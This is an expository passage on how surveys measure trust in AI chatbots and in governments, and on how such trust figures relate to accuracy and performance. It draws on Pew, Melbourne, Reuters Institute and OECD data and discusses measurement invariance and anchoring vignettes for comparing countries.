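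Helpfulness ratings are also a poor measure of whether people think chatbots are accurate. Pew Research Center had asked about accuracy directly earlier in the year, in *Where do Americans get health information, and what do they trust?* (2026). According to Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, only 18% rated chatbots' health information extremely or very accurate, while nearly half called the chatbots very convenient and more than 40% called the information easy to understand. The two surveys defined health users differently, so the 18% and the 47% describe slightly different groups. Still, the figures could both be right, because someone can find a chatbot's explanation of a cholesterol test very helpful without being confident in every detail.

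Even the reported number of users depends on the wording of the question. In February, 20% of American adults told Pew they used chatbots "to get medical advice". Four months later, when Pew asked about eight specific purposes, including understanding a lab result and getting information quickly, the figure was 34%. Some of the increase may be real, but a list of examples also reminds people of uses they would not have called medical advice.

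### Distrust of the company

Some survey questions about trust in AI measure trust in the people who make it. In Pew's February survey, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". This doesn't show that 59% distrust AI's answers, because responsibility covers privacy, jobs, safety and much else. A person may think that a company is greedy and still think that its assistant is usually right about tax deadlines.

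Pew asked people who don't use chatbots about both kinds of distrust. Of this group, 54% said concern about their personal information was a major reason for not using them, and 45% cited distrust of chatbots' accuracy as a major reason. Lack of interest was the most common major reason, at 60%. The accuracy item is one of the few in any of these surveys that measures trust in chatbots' reliability, but Pew put it only to non-users, who have the least experience of whether the answers are right.

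People who do use them show a similar split. In Kikuchi and colleagues' survey, 47% of health users found the information extremely or very helpful, but only 29% were extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot. The Melbourne definition counts both relying on a system and giving it information, so it would combine these two attitudes into a single score.

Gillespie and colleagues also built a statistical model of what predicts trust in AI. The strongest predictor was a group of opinions about whether current laws and safeguards are adequate and whether companies, universities and governments will use AI in the public interest. These opinions may be reasonable grounds for trust, but a data scandal or a new law could change them, and therefore the survey figures, even if the accuracy of AI answers stayed the same.

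### Surveys that ask about answers

The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, asks whether people trust AI chatbots' answers, which is closer to what an audit measures. Its *Digital News Report 2026* is the newest international survey to do so. About a fifth of people across the countries surveyed trust the answers, compared with 37% who trust the news in general, according to Press Gazette. In the UK, the figure for chatbots was 6%.

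These figures are much lower than the Melbourne ones, but the surveys differ too much in subject and wording to show that people trust AI in general and not its answers. A survey about news also makes people think of politics and current events, where assistants have done badly, rather than of recipes or spreadsheets.

Trust also depends heavily on who is asked. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* gives a figure of 44% for active users in the same report, compared with a fifth of people overall. This difference doesn't show whether experience raises trust, because people who trust the answers are more likely to become users. Only 10% of people get news from chatbots in a given week, so at least half of the fifth who say they trust the answers did not use a chatbot for news that week. They may be going by chatbots' reputation or by their experience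 with other kinds of question.

An earlier survey in six countries, Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), asked about individual products. On average, 29% of people said they trusted ChatGPT, 18% Gemini, and 12% each Copilot and Meta AI. Most other brands were below 10%, mainly because few people had heard of them. These figures can't be read as opinions about accuracy, because people who have never heard of a product can't say they trust it. If 40% of people know a product and half of them trust it, it gets 20%, the same as a product that everyone knows and one in five trusts. The survey's figure for AI-generated search answers excludes people who had never seen one. Of those who had, 50% said they trusted them.

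### Do people separate trust from accuracy?

All this assumes that respondents distinguish between trusting a system, finding it trustworthy and thinking it accurate. An experiment published in May 2026 gives some reason to doubt that they do. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 British adults the output of an AI that checks pictures of skin lesions for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was not a conversational assistant. Each person saw 15 predictions, each with a score for how likely the lesion was to be melanoma, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the parts of the picture that most influenced the result.

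For every prediction, participants moved three sliders from 0 to 100 to show how far they trusted it, how trustworthy it was, and how accurate they thought it was. The averages were 70, 70 and 72. The ratings also rose and fell together almost perfectly:

| Pair of ratings | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Trust and trustworthiness | .93 |
| Trustworthiness and estimated accuracy | .91 |
| Trust and estimated accuracy | .87 |

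A correlation of 1 would mean that one rating could be calculated exactly from the other. Squaring the correlations shows that any two ratings shared between 76% and 86% of their variation. Ventura and colleagues merged the first two into a single measure and doubt that people can reliably tell the three ideas apart without more guidance.

The design of the study probably contributed to the high correlations. Participants set three similar sliders 15 times, which makes it easy to put all three in about the same place. The researchers also paid a £1.50 bonus to the 10% of participants who best estimated the AI's accuracy, which gave everyone a reason to keep accuracy in mind. And the AI's predictions were about other people's moles, with no tone of voice, requests for private information or flattery, so participants had little to trust or distrust except whether the predictions were right.

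When a researcher asks people to rate a particular prediction from 0 to 100, it seems to matter little whether the question uses the word "trust" or "accurate". Either rating can be treated, with some caution, as a probability and used to calculate a trust–accuracy gap. Questions about AI in general are less useful for this. Ventura and colleagues also gave participants a 30-item questionnaire about their trust in the system as a whole, and the scores barely reflected how well the AI had performed. Participants had seen different sets of predictions, some with more errors than others. The set they saw accounted for 6.4% of the variation in their ratings of individual predictions, but only 0.2% of the variation in their questionnaire scores.

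The gap between 65% and 46% in the Melbourne results doesn't prove that people distinguish accuracy from trust. Suppose each person has a single overall opinion of AI, scored from 0 to 100. People agree that AI is accurate if their opinion is above 45, and say they are willing to trust it if their opinion is above 60, because promising to rely on something feels like a bigger step than complimenting it. A survey could then find 65% for one question and 46% for the other even though both measured the same opinion. To find out whether people separate the two ideas, researchers would have to change one thing at a time, for instance by describing two equally accurate assistants, one of which sells its users' data. If people rated that assistant just as accurate but trusted it less, the ideas would be separate in practice. If both ratings fell, even a question about accuracy would partly be measuring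 something else.

### Use without trust

Because stated trust is so hard to interpret, we can look at what people do instead. The simplest behaviour to count is use, and more than a billion people now use AI. In the Melbourne survey, people who trusted AI more tended to use it more often, with a correlation of .48, but trust explained less than a quarter of the variation in use. Only 46% of respondents were willing to trust AI, while 66% said they used it at least every few months. At least 20% therefore used AI without being willing to trust the kind they had been asked about.

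People may have good reasons to use AI they don't fully trust. Among Americans who use chatbots, 51% use them for fun and 48% to make or edit images or videos, where there may be no right answer. In Kikuchi and colleagues' survey, 28% of all adults said they used chatbots to get health information quickly, and 22% cited low cost. A person who can't get a doctor's appointment for three weeks may ask a chatbot she considers mediocre. At work, 48% of employees in the Melbourne survey feared being left behind if they did not use AI, and that fear could keep someone using a tool whose output they doubt.

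Among employees, trust in AI at work correlated .46 with how often they used it there. Gillespie and colleagues then modeled use on trust along with employees' AI literacy (mostly their own ratings of their knowledge and skill), their employer's support for AI, and the good and bad effects they had noticed. The coefficient for trust fell to .05, while that for literacy was .46. Most of the apparent link between trust and use may therefore arise because people who feel competent with AI both use it more and trust it more. The model can't show what causes what, because all the answers came from one survey at one time, but it makes use a weak stand-in for trust.

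### Relying on answers without checking

Following an answer without checking it is closer to trust than use is, particularly to the unquestioning attitude that Nguyen describes. The best-known result on this from the Melbourne survey is that two in three employees who use AI at work (66%) have relied on its output without evaluating it. The figure includes everyone who did not answer "never":

| How often employees relied on AI output without evaluating it | Share |
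|---|---|
| Never | 34% |
| Rarely | 24% |
| Sometimes, often or very often | 42% |

The 66% includes both someone who once pasted an AI-written sentence into an email without reading it closely and someone who does this every day with financial figures. The 42% is a better measure of habit, but neither figure shows what was at stake.

The same survey also asked employees how often they verify the accuracy of AI output before using it, and 56% said most of the time or always, which is more reassuring. The two results are compatible because people who usually check can still skip it occasionally. Only 34% said they had never relied on unevaluated output, so at least 22% must have reported both checking at least most of the time and sometimes relying on output they hadn't evaluated. A journalist could therefore cite this survey to support either "most workers check AI's answers" or "most workers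 don't check AI's answers."

People also have reason to overstate how carefully they check AI output, since admitting carelessness is embarrassing. Gillespie and colleagues warn that even an anonymous survey may understate carelessness. Their figures are consistent with this, as 47% of employees said they had used AI in ways that could be considered inappropriate, while 63% had seen or heard of other people doing so. The gap doesn't prove dishonesty, because several people may have seen or heard about the same colleague. Embarrassment also didn't stop everyone from admitting problems, since 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

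Employees with more trust in AI engaged with it less critically, with a coefficient of −.24 after the researchers accounted for literacy and the other factors. Gillespie and colleagues read this as a warning against blind trust. They may be right, but sensible employees would also produce this pattern if some had better tools or easier tasks than others. An employee whose assistant almost never makes a mistake in formatting tables has reason to trust it and stop checking. The survey has no data on whether the output was right, so its results can't distinguish her from a colleague who is equally relaxed about an assistant that invents legal cases.

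### Checking health advice

People might be more likely to check information when it concerns their health. In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people from several countries in May 2024, using a website that pays people to take part in research. The researchers asked participants which online sources they had used for health information in the past year, what they thought of the information, and whether they had cross-checked or followed it.

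| Source | Users | Cross-checked | Followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | 291 | 49.5% | 63.2% |
| Health websites | 203 | 31.0% | 65.0% |
| Health forums | 84 | 22.6% | 58.3% |
| AI chatbots | 63 | 19.4% | 48.4% |

The chatbot figures come from 12 people who checked the advice and 30 who followed it. With so few users, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way for checking and twelve for following. People checked chatbots less often than search engines, and that difference is too large to put down to chance. The difference in how often they followed the advice is much less certain.

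People's trust ratings would not have predicted these differences in behavior. The median trustworthiness rating was 4 out of 5 for every source in the survey, including chatbots, search engines and health websites. Either people trusted all the sources equally and behaved differently for other reasons, or the five-point scale was too coarse to pick up differences in trust.

Yun and Bickmore describe the chatbot users as more cautious, which fits their lower rate of following advice but not their lower rate of checking it. People who never meant to act on a chatbot's answer may have seen no need to check it. They may also have asked chatbots about less serious things. 27% had asked a chatbot about medication, while 51% had asked a search engine, and a dose needs checking more urgently than a tip about stretching. People probably also searched the web far more often than they consulted a chatbot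 in 2024, so they had more chances to check something. And because a search engine returns a page of competing links, someone who opens two of them may count that as cross-checking.

The survey is also dated. ChatGPT's models were weaker in May 2024 than they are now, and 21% of the survey's technically confident sample had used a chatbot for health, compared with 34% of all American adults two years later.

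### Opening the sources

Many assistants now link to their sources, so a user can check an answer with one click, but it is hard to learn from surveys how many users do. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, a third of people who had seen AI search answers said they consistently clicked through to the sources, and 28% said they rarely or never did. In the institute's 2026 report, according to The Decoder, only 4% regularly click through from AI-generated news to the original.

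The two surveys covered different countries and used different questions, and people may behave differently on a search page than with a chatbot. Even so, the gap between about 33% and 4% is so large that at least one figure is probably a poor guide to how often people open sources in general. Both figures depend on people's memory of a small, habitual action that few have reason to remember, and on how they interpret "regularly" or "consistently".

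A log of clicks would avoid both problems, but it would still be an imperfect measure of checking. People open links for reasons other than doubt, such as wanting to read the whole story, and they can check an answer without opening its links. In Yun and Bickmore's survey, the chatbot users who described how they checked mostly mentioned Google searches and established medical websites. A log of clicks on the chatbot's own links would have missed those checks. Villavicencio and colleagues recorded web searches as well as clicks, but in an experiment rather than in everyday use.

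Even with a complete log, researchers would need to know which answers were right, because how often people check answers or follow advice doesn't show whether they noticed which answers were wrong.

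## How have surveys compared trust in governments with how governments perform?

American election researchers have surveyed trust in government since at least 1952, according to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, 2021). Figures comparable across many countries became common only in this century. González and Smith (2017), in *The accuracy of measures of institutional trust in household surveys*, found seven international surveys that had collected such figures regularly since 2002.

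For a long time, pollsters asked the public about trust while experts separately rated governments on matters such as corruption and the rule of law. Much of the interest in the polls came from worry about falling trust, but a fall is bad news only if the government still deserves the trust it has lost. Dozens of studies examined whether better performance raises trust. But in her working paper *Trust in Government Redux* (2022), the Harvard political scientist Pippa Norris points out that most of the international research covered established democracies with a free press and well-educated citizens. It therefore couldn't show whether people elsewhere judge their governments accurately.

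### Culture or performance?

Political scientists disagree about why people trust institutions. According to the cultural theory, people learn to trust or distrust authority early in life, so their trust may have little to do with the government they have now. According to the institutional theory, people trust institutions that perform well. Trust can track performance only if the institutional theory is at least partly right.

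The end of Communism in Europe made it easier to test the two theories, because adults had grown up under one system and now lived under another. *Trust, distrust and skepticism* (Mishler and Rose, 1997) used surveys about 15 institutions in nine Central and Eastern European countries. Most people were sceptical rather than distrustful, although researchers had expected Communist rule to leave widespread distrust. People's upbringing affected their trust mainly indirectly, while their opinions of current economic and political performance had larger and more direct effects. They disliked the state of the economy but expected it to improve, and they valued freedoms they had lacked under Communism.

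In *What Are the Origins of Political Trust?* (2001), the same two researchers tested the theories again in ten post-Communist countries. They used a national version of each theory, based on a country's culture or economic record, and an individual version, based on a person's upbringing or view of how the country was doing. The institutional theory explained trust much better than the cultural one, and its individual version explained it best.

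This is good evidence that childhood doesn't fix people's trust for life, but weaker evidence that trust tracks performance, because the best predictor was what people thought of performance. Someone who trusts the government because they believe a false report of a booming economy fits the individual version. Mishler and Rose also found in 1997 that people judged all the institutions along a single dimension. People who judge honest courts and corrupt police alike will be wrong about at least one of them.

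Both theories can also apply to the same person. OECD (2021) cites a study of Italy 25 years after a large corruption scandal, which found that people who had lived through the scandal in their formative years trusted government less than other Italians did. Their lower trust fits both theories because they experienced the government's bad performance while growing up.

### Four combinations of trust and trustworthiness

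In her book *In Praise of Skepticism* (2022), Norris examines whether people trust the governments that deserve it. She draws on four decades of surveys, with more than 650,000 respondents in over 100 societies. She counts a government as trustworthy if it is competent, honest and impartial, and sorts people's judgements into four kinds.

| | Government is trustworthy | Government is untrustworthy |
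|---|---|---|
| Citizen trusts it | Skeptical trust | Credulous trust |
| Citizen doesn't trust it | Cynical mistrust | Skeptical mistrust |

"Skeptical" here describes someone who judges on evidence, so a skeptic can trust a government. An earlier version of the scheme, in Political Quarterly, called credulous trust by the milder name "compliant trust". Norris thinks people underestimate the danger of credulous trust, according to the lecture summary in WAPOR's *In Praise of Skepticism* (2022). Another lecture summary, ConTrust's *Trust, gullibility and skepticism*, mentions people who drank bleach as a cure for Covid-19 and O'Neill's example of people who gave their savings to Bernard Madoff.

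People's trust can match a government's trustworthiness by luck, as it can with AI assistants. A woman who trusts every government would count as a skeptical truster in Norway and a credulous one under a corrupt dictatorship. Before classifying her as skeptical, a researcher needs some evidence that she would trust a worse government less.

### Trust and performance in about 80 societies

In a working paper, Norris compared countries using the European Values Survey and World Values Survey of 2017 to 2021, which covered about 80 societies. Respondents rated their confidence in the government, parliament, political parties and civil service, from "a great deal" to "none at all", and Norris combined the answers into a 100-point index.

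Survey respondents who were satisfied with the political system and believed there was little corruption trusted the authorities more, in free and repressive countries alike. In ten repressive or less free countries, respondents also said whether they thought the government was competent, wanted to serve the country and was free of corruption. All three opinions were associated with higher trust, competence most strongly. People under very different regimes therefore seem to want much the same from a government.

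But such results can't show whether the opinions are accurate or which came first. Norris gives the example of Donald Trump. About a third of Americans called him honest and trustworthy in Gallup polls, although fact checkers counted more than 30,000 false or misleading claims during his first term. These people may have misjudged him, or they may have already supported him and considered him honest as a result.

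Norris therefore compared each country's average trust with seven outside ratings. Six came from the World Bank, which compiles expert assessments of governments, and one from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project that also relies on experts. She called a society "open" if it scored above average on V-Dem's index of free expression and access to alternative sources of information, and "closed" if it scored below.

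| Outside rating | Correlation with trust, 43 open societies | Correlation with trust, 35 closed societies |
|---|---|---|
| Control of corruption | .58 | −.01 |
| Government effectiveness | .59 | .05 |
| Rule of law | .58 | .00 |
| Regulatory quality | .51 | −.14 |
| Political stability | .40 | −.06 |
| Voice and accountability | .52 | −.60 |
| All six World Bank ratings together | .56 | −.15 |
| Liberal democracy (V-Dem) | .37 | −.64 |

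In open societies, people reported more trust where experts rated the government more highly. Norway, Sweden and Denmark scored high on both, and Italy and Spain scored much lower. The combined rating accounted for only about 31% of the differences in trust between these countries. In closed societies, five of the six World Bank ratings had no significant link with trust. Ratings for voice and liberal democracy had a strong negative link, so within this group, people under more autocratic regimes reported more trust.

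The contrast is striking, but the two groups are crude. The closed group includes Mexico and Brazil, where trust was very low, as well as China and Vietnam, where it was very high. *In Praise of Skepticism* (2023), a review of the book with the same title, criticizes the two-way split for losing a lot of information and questions whether the same mechanism could be equally strong in Croatia and China. The review places Croatia among the closed societies, whereas the working paper describes it as open, so countries near the dividing line may easily be classified either way. Nearly all the closed societies also had poor governance ratings, and a correlation is harder to find when countries differ little on one of the two measures.

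Norris also expected citizens' skills to matter and used schooling as a stand-in for them. Trust and the World Bank's combined rating correlated at .78 in the 31 open societies with more educated populations, and at −.95 in the nine with less educated populations. Norris takes this as evidence that people need skills as well as free information to judge a government.

However, nine countries is a very small sample. People who can't judge governments should trust good and bad ones about equally, which would produce a weak correlation, so something else must explain the nearly perfect negative one, in which people trust worse governments more. The figures also describe countries rather than people, and countries with more schooling differ in many other ways, including wealth. A better test would be whether educated people trust good governments more, and bad governments less, than less educated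 people in the same country do.

### Why people in closed societies report so much trust

Norris considers three explanations for the mismatch in closed societies, and they have very different implications for measurement.

People may value order and growth more than the qualities that experts rate. The economies of China and Vietnam have grown very fast, and someone who trusts a government for making her family richer isn't necessarily mistaken. Norris's evidence that people everywhere want competent, honest and impartial governments only partly counts against this explanation, because people can agree that competence matters but disagree about what it means.

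People may also be afraid to answer honestly. Researchers can check for this with a list experiment. In an invented example, half the respondents see the names of three public figures and report only how many they support. The other half see the same names plus the president's. If the averages are 1.2 and 1.7, about 50% support the president, though no one was asked about the president directly. If 80% claim to support the president when an interviewer asks directly, fear may account for the other 30 points. Norris reports that such experiments have found large gaps in repressive countries. When people claim trust out of fear, there is no real trust to classify as credulous or skeptical.

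Finally, people may trust a bad government because state media praise it and censors silence its critics. Only this explanation makes the trust credulous, though the 2023 review argues that even these citizens are hardly too eager to believe, since they accept the only information available to them. Norris concludes that fear is part of the answer and that misleading information probably is too, but the country averages can't show how much each contributes.

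### Asking what a government would do

A person who reports little trust in "the government" may be thinking of its competence, its honesty or its leader. The OECD has tried to make such questions more precise in its guidelines for national statistics offices (OECD, 2017). It found good evidence that surveys can measure trust in other people, but considered measures of trust in institutions more experimental. It recommends a 0-to-10 answer scale and advises against agree-or-disagree questions. The guidelines also include sample questions about what people expect of others and what they have experienced themselves, as well as experiments that observe trusting behaviour.

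The OECD's Trust Survey, which began in 2021, asks about people's expectations by describing a situation and asking how likely a public institution is to behave well in it. In one question from OECD (2021), someone offers a public employee money for faster access to a public service, and respondents rate how likely the employee is to refuse, from 0 ("very unlikely") to 10 ("very likely").

The latest results are in the OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026), which covers 33 member countries and five candidates for membership. The table gives averages for the members and counts answers from 6 to 10.

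| What people rated | Share answering 6 to 10 |
|---|---|
| Public bodies would use personal data only for legitimate purposes | 52% |
| Government institutions would be ready to protect lives in a large-scale emergency | 51% |
| The government would base a decision on the best available evidence | 42% |
| The government would support people affected by an economic crisis | 41% |
| The government would refuse a company's demand for a policy that could harm society | 32% |
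| General trust in the national government | 40% |

The general figure of 40% doesn't show the 20-point gap between trust in government to handle data properly and trust in it to stand up to companies. A government that wanted to deserve more trust would learn more from the separate answers. The OECD calls scores of 6 to 10 "high or moderately high" trust, although it advises against arbitrary labels like "high" and "low" in its own guidelines.

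OECD (2021) goes too far in describing these questions as a measure of an institution's trustworthiness. The answers are evidence of what people expect, and officials may be taking bribes even if most people expect them to refuse. In the more careful foreword to the 2026 results, OECD presents the survey as a complement to indicators of how governments perform. The specific questions do have the advantage that somebody could, at least in principle, check the answers, for example by counting how often officials refuse bribes. No such count could show whether a government deserves a rating of 7.

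Measured trust in government also varies with the survey. OECD (2024) compared its 2023 results with those of other international surveys. Differences between countries in the Gallup World Poll accounted for 68% of the variation in the OECD's figures, compared with only 28% for the European and World Values Surveys. The latter corresponds to a correlation of about .53, so these two surveys of trust agreed with each other no better than one of them agreed with expert ratings of government in open societies, where Norris found a correlation of .56. The OECD attributes the weaker match partly to the years between the surveys, and the questions and scales also differed. These comparisons also don't account for the possibility that people in different countries use the scales differently.

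### When performance and trust move apart

A second survey of the same countries can show whether trust changes when performance does. Greece is the OECD's main example of a country where trust did not rise with performance. Greek unemployment fell from 16% in 2020 to 8.5% in 2025, and the OECD also credits Greece with better public finances and faster public services. Yet trust in the national government fell from 32% in 2023 to 24% in 2025, as ot.gr (2026) reports.

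The OECD suggests that trust follows improvements after a delay, particularly where a deep crisis has damaged trust. This is plausible, since in another long-running survey, trust in the Greek government fell to 7% in 2012, at the worst point of the economic crisis, and never returned to its pre-2008 average in the years up to 2023. Lee and See described a similar delay among machine operators after a repair. But almost any mismatch between trust and performance can be explained as a delay unless its expected length is stated in advance. Greeks may instead be judging other things, since the survey found that most of their views on public integrity had stayed the same or become slightly worse. The OECD's explanation also calls for some caution because it favors a member government, and officials from member countries suggest changes to how the OECD presents the results.

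Trust can also change much faster than institutions usually do. In Japan, the share of people who trust the national government rose by 22 percentage points between 2021 and 2025. The country's culture and the quality of its civil service are unlikely to have changed that much in four years, so people were probably responding to something more immediate, such as particular leaders or events.

### Expert opinion as the measure of performance

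The outside ratings that Norris calls "objective" consist largely of expert opinion. Better measures are hard to find. A chapter on the OECD survey in a World Bank handbook notes that measures of what governance achieves are still scarce, partly because choosing them requires a view about what good government is. Economic results are easier to count, but judging a government by them means crediting or blaming it for much that it doesn't control, such as a pandemic or a slump in world trade.

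Relying on experts creates a problem for Norris's main finding, because open information could make the public agree with the experts without making either group more accurate. In an open society, both groups follow much of the same news, so a corruption scandal will lower both the experts' ratings and the public's trust. In a closed society, the public watches state television while the experts read foreign reports. Norris's interpretation is still more likely, because a free press does uncover real corruption, but the correlations alone can't rule out shared news as the explanation.

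Trust may also affect performance. OECD (2021) argues that trusted governments can carry out reforms more easily because people believe their promises to compensate those who lose out. It cites a survey from the time of France's "yellow vest" protests, in which people expected a carbon tax to hurt the poor most even if the government paid compensation, possibly because they doubted the payments would last. A distrusted government may therefore have to drop a good policy, and then look less competent. If trust improves performance, the two will be correlated across countries even where people pay no attention to performance. The OECD acknowledges that the evidence for such effects on long-term policies is mixed.

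### From governments to AI assistants

Norris's four combinations can also be applied to AI assistants. Credulous trust becomes overreliance, where a user believes a wrong answer, and cynical mistrust becomes underreliance, where a user rejects a right one. The OECD's questions can be adapted too. Instead of asking how far people trust ChatGPT, a survey could ask them to imagine asking it whether two common medicines can be taken together, and to estimate the chance, from 0% to 100%, that its answer would be right. Researchers could then ask ChatGPT many such questions and compare the share it answers correctly with people's estimates. The survey would need to ask for percentages because a 7 on the OECD's scale doesn't mean a 70% chance.

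Norris's result for open and closed societies also suggests recording what users know about the assistants. People who have read independent test results might judge assistants more accurately than people who have seen only the companies' advertising, and an average over both groups would hide the difference.

Researchers who study assistants can grade the answers one by one instead of relying on experts' general impressions. They also have less reason to worry that trust affects performance. A user's confidence doesn't change whether a model gives the right date for a treaty, although it may change how much she tells the model about her symptoms, and so how good the advice is. Researchers can also randomly assign people a better or worse assistant and see whether people trust the better one more, which nobody can do with governments.

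But grading answers covers only part of what Norris means by trustworthiness. The term also covers whether an assistant's advice is honest and impartial, for instance when someone asks what to buy and the assistant's owner sells one of the products. To judge this, researchers often have to rely on panels of people who may disagree, much as they do with governments.

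## Can trust scores from different countries be compared?

In the Melbourne survey, 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies. Nigeria had the highest figure (79%) and Finland the lowest (25%). Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* suggests that people in emerging economies may trust AI more because they have more to gain from it. That is plausible, since a chatbot that can explain a rash is more useful to someone who lives a day's journey from a doctor. But differences in translation, in how people answer surveys and in who was surveyed could produce a gap between Nigeria and Finland even if Nigerians and Finns trusted AI equally.

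### Translation and meaning

Gillespie and colleagues had professional translators put the survey into each country's main languages and other translators put it back into English. Back-translation catches words whose meaning has changed, but it can miss a change in strength. Suppose a translator renders "somewhat willing" with a phrase that sounds closer to "quite keen". A second translator could easily turn that phrase back into "somewhat willing", but fewer respondents would choose it than would choose an accurate translation. Because "somewhat willing" is the weakest answer that counts as trust, this one phrase could lower a country's trust figure by many points.

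The researchers also tested the survey before the launch on about 1,500 people, all living in the UK, the US or Australia, so these trials couldn't reveal problems with the Arabic or Finnish version. One way to find such problems is to interview a few people in each language about how they understood the questions and answers. Another is to give bilingual people both versions. If the same people report more trust in one language than in the other, the wording may be responsible.

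People in different countries can understand a survey question differently even when it is translated perfectly. Researchers have long measured social trust by asking whether "most people" can be trusted. In *How General Is Trust in "Most People"?*, Delhey, Newton and Welzel (2011) used data from 51 countries to estimate how wide a circle of people respondents had in mind, which they call the radius of trust. The radius is wide if people who trust "most people" also tend to trust strangers and foreigners, and narrow if they mainly trust their relatives and neighbours. It was much narrower in countries with a Confucian heritage than in rich countries with a Protestant one. *Individualist–Collectivist Culture and Trust Radius* (2015), which covers up to 44,845 people in 36 countries, links a wide radius to individualist culture. Two countries could therefore have the same share of people who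 trust "most people", even though respondents in one are thinking of people in general and respondents in the other are thinking mainly of their local community.

The word "AI" raises a similar problem. The definition and descriptions in the Melbourne survey help, but people's experience still differed. Among those who answered about generative AI, 60% in emerging economies had experience of it, compared with 45% in advanced ones. The others were judging it by reputation. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so a Chinese respondent and a German one may also have different assistants in mind. Researchers could adapt Delhey and colleagues' method by also asking about particular tools and checking which of those ratings best predict the general answer. They could also compare only people who have used the same assistant.

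### Habits in answering

Some people tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, and some tend to choose the ends of a scale. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, list both habits among the reasons people with the same opinion can give different answers. If either habit is more common in one country than in another, the resulting difference in answers will look like a difference in opinion.

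Survey answering habits can affect a country's average trust score and the share of its people counted as willing to trust differently. Agreeing too readily raises both. Choosing extreme answers can change the average but not the share, because "somewhat willing" and "completely willing" both count as willing. Choosing the middle answer lowers the share. Japan and Germany, for example, both averaged 3.5 on the seven-point trust scale, but 28% of people in Japan counted as willing, compared with 32% in Germany.

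A survey can check whether people say yes to everything by asking about both good and bad things. People who do should report more optimism and more worry.

| Answer | Emerging economies | Advanced economies |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to trust AI | 57% | 39% |
| At least moderately optimistic | 82% | 61% |
| At least moderately excited | 74% | 51% |
| At least moderately worried | 56% | 64% |

People in emerging economies reported more of the positive feelings but less worry, so a general habit of saying yes can't explain the whole difference. But individual countries vary. On five-point scales, Nigerians rated the benefits of AI 4.1 on average and the risks 3.2, which looks like a real opinion. Colombians rated the benefits 3.9 and the risks 3.8, among the highest in the survey for both. They may expect a lot of both good and harm, or they may favour the upper part of the scale.

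People also judge by different standards. King and colleagues quote the economist Amartya Sen on the Indian state of Kerala, which had the country's highest literacy and longevity but also by far the highest rate of self-reported illness. Bihar, with much worse medical care, had one of the lowest rates. People who see doctors and read about health probably notice illnesses that others take for granted. *A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage* describes an economy that seems moderate to a Yemeni and destitute to a Kuwaiti. Similarly, an assistant that makes three mistakes in ten answers may impress someone who has no other source of advice but frustrate someone with a good library.

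### Three levels of measurement invariance

Researchers can test whether a set of questions works in the same way everywhere. They treat each answer as the result of an underlying level of trust, T:

answer = a + bT

Here b is how much the answer changes with trust, and a is a constant added to everyone's answer. The tests have three levels, and passing each one allows more kinds of comparison between countries than the last.

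| Level | What has to be the same in every country | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong together | Whether people have the same general idea of trust |
| Metric | Also b for each question | How trust relates to other things, such as use |
| Scalar | Also a for each question | Average levels of trust |

To run the tests, researchers fit the formula to several questions and all the countries at once. They first let a and b vary between countries, then require b to be the same everywhere, and finally require a to be the same too. If the formula fits much worse after either requirement is added, the questions have failed the test at that level.

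The trust score in the Melbourne survey combines seven questions, including one on relying on AI's output and one on giving it personal information. Suppose people in two countries have the same underlying trust, 4 on the scale, but a scandal over leaked records has made everyone in the second country more careful with data. People in the first country answer 4 to both questions, while people in the second answer 4 to the question about output and 3 to the one about information. Averaging the two questions gives 4 for the first country and 3.5 for the second, although trust is equal. The scalar level fails because a differs for one question. The metric level still holds, so a researcher could safely study whether people with more trust use AI more.

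Questions about political institutions often fail in this way. In the 2010 Life in Transition Survey, people in 35 European and former Soviet countries rated their trust in various institutions. Trust in the police and armed forces correlated strongly with trust in the government, parliament and parties in Uzbekistan (.81) but weakly in Italy (.33). A simpler scale, with questions about the government, parliament, parties and local government, did better. It passed the configural test in all 35 countries, and the metric test once researchers let b vary for local government. It narrowly failed the scalar test, even after they relaxed that test for two questions. Researchers could therefore study what correlates with political trust in these countries, but had to be cautious about ranking the countries by their level of trust.

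Gillespie and colleagues report that answers to the questions within each of their scales correlated well with one another. This is necessary for scalar invariance but doesn't establish it, because answers can correlate perfectly within every country even if equally trusting people in different countries choose different scores. There is no mention of an invariance test in the methods appendix, so the survey's correlations are better supported than its ranking of countries.

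### Anchoring vignettes

King and colleagues proposed measuring differences in how people use a scale and then correcting for them. Respondents rate themselves and then several people described in short stories, called vignettes, on the same scale. Everyone reads about the same people, so if two groups rate them differently, the groups must be using the scale differently.

They tried this with 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican states, asking how much say people had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. Mexicans had recently voted out a ruling party in a free election, and nothing similar had happened in China, yet the Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans. Comparing people's ratings of themselves with their ratings of the vignettes reversed this result. One vignette described a man called Moses, who has no clean water,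 can't vote, and believes that nobody in the government cares. Of the Chinese respondents, 40% rated their own say below his.

The same method could make trust in assistants comparable. Suppose researchers in two countries describe three assistants that got 50, 70 and 90 out of 100 everyday questions right. They ask people how willing they would be to trust each one, and how willing they are to trust the assistant they use themselves. These are the answers of two invented respondents on a scale from 1 to 7:

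| Assistant | Respondent in country P | Respondent in country Q |
|---|---|---|
| Her own | 6 | 4 |
| Described, 50% right | 5 | 1 |
| Described, 70% right | 6 | 3 |
| Described, 90% right | 7 | 5 |

The Melbourne survey counts only answers of 5 or more as trust, so it would count the woman in P as trusting her assistant and the woman in Q as not trusting hers. But the woman in P would give a 5 even to an assistant that is wrong half the time. She rates her own assistant the same as the one that is right 70% of the time, while the woman in Q rates hers between the ones that are right 70% and 90% of the time.

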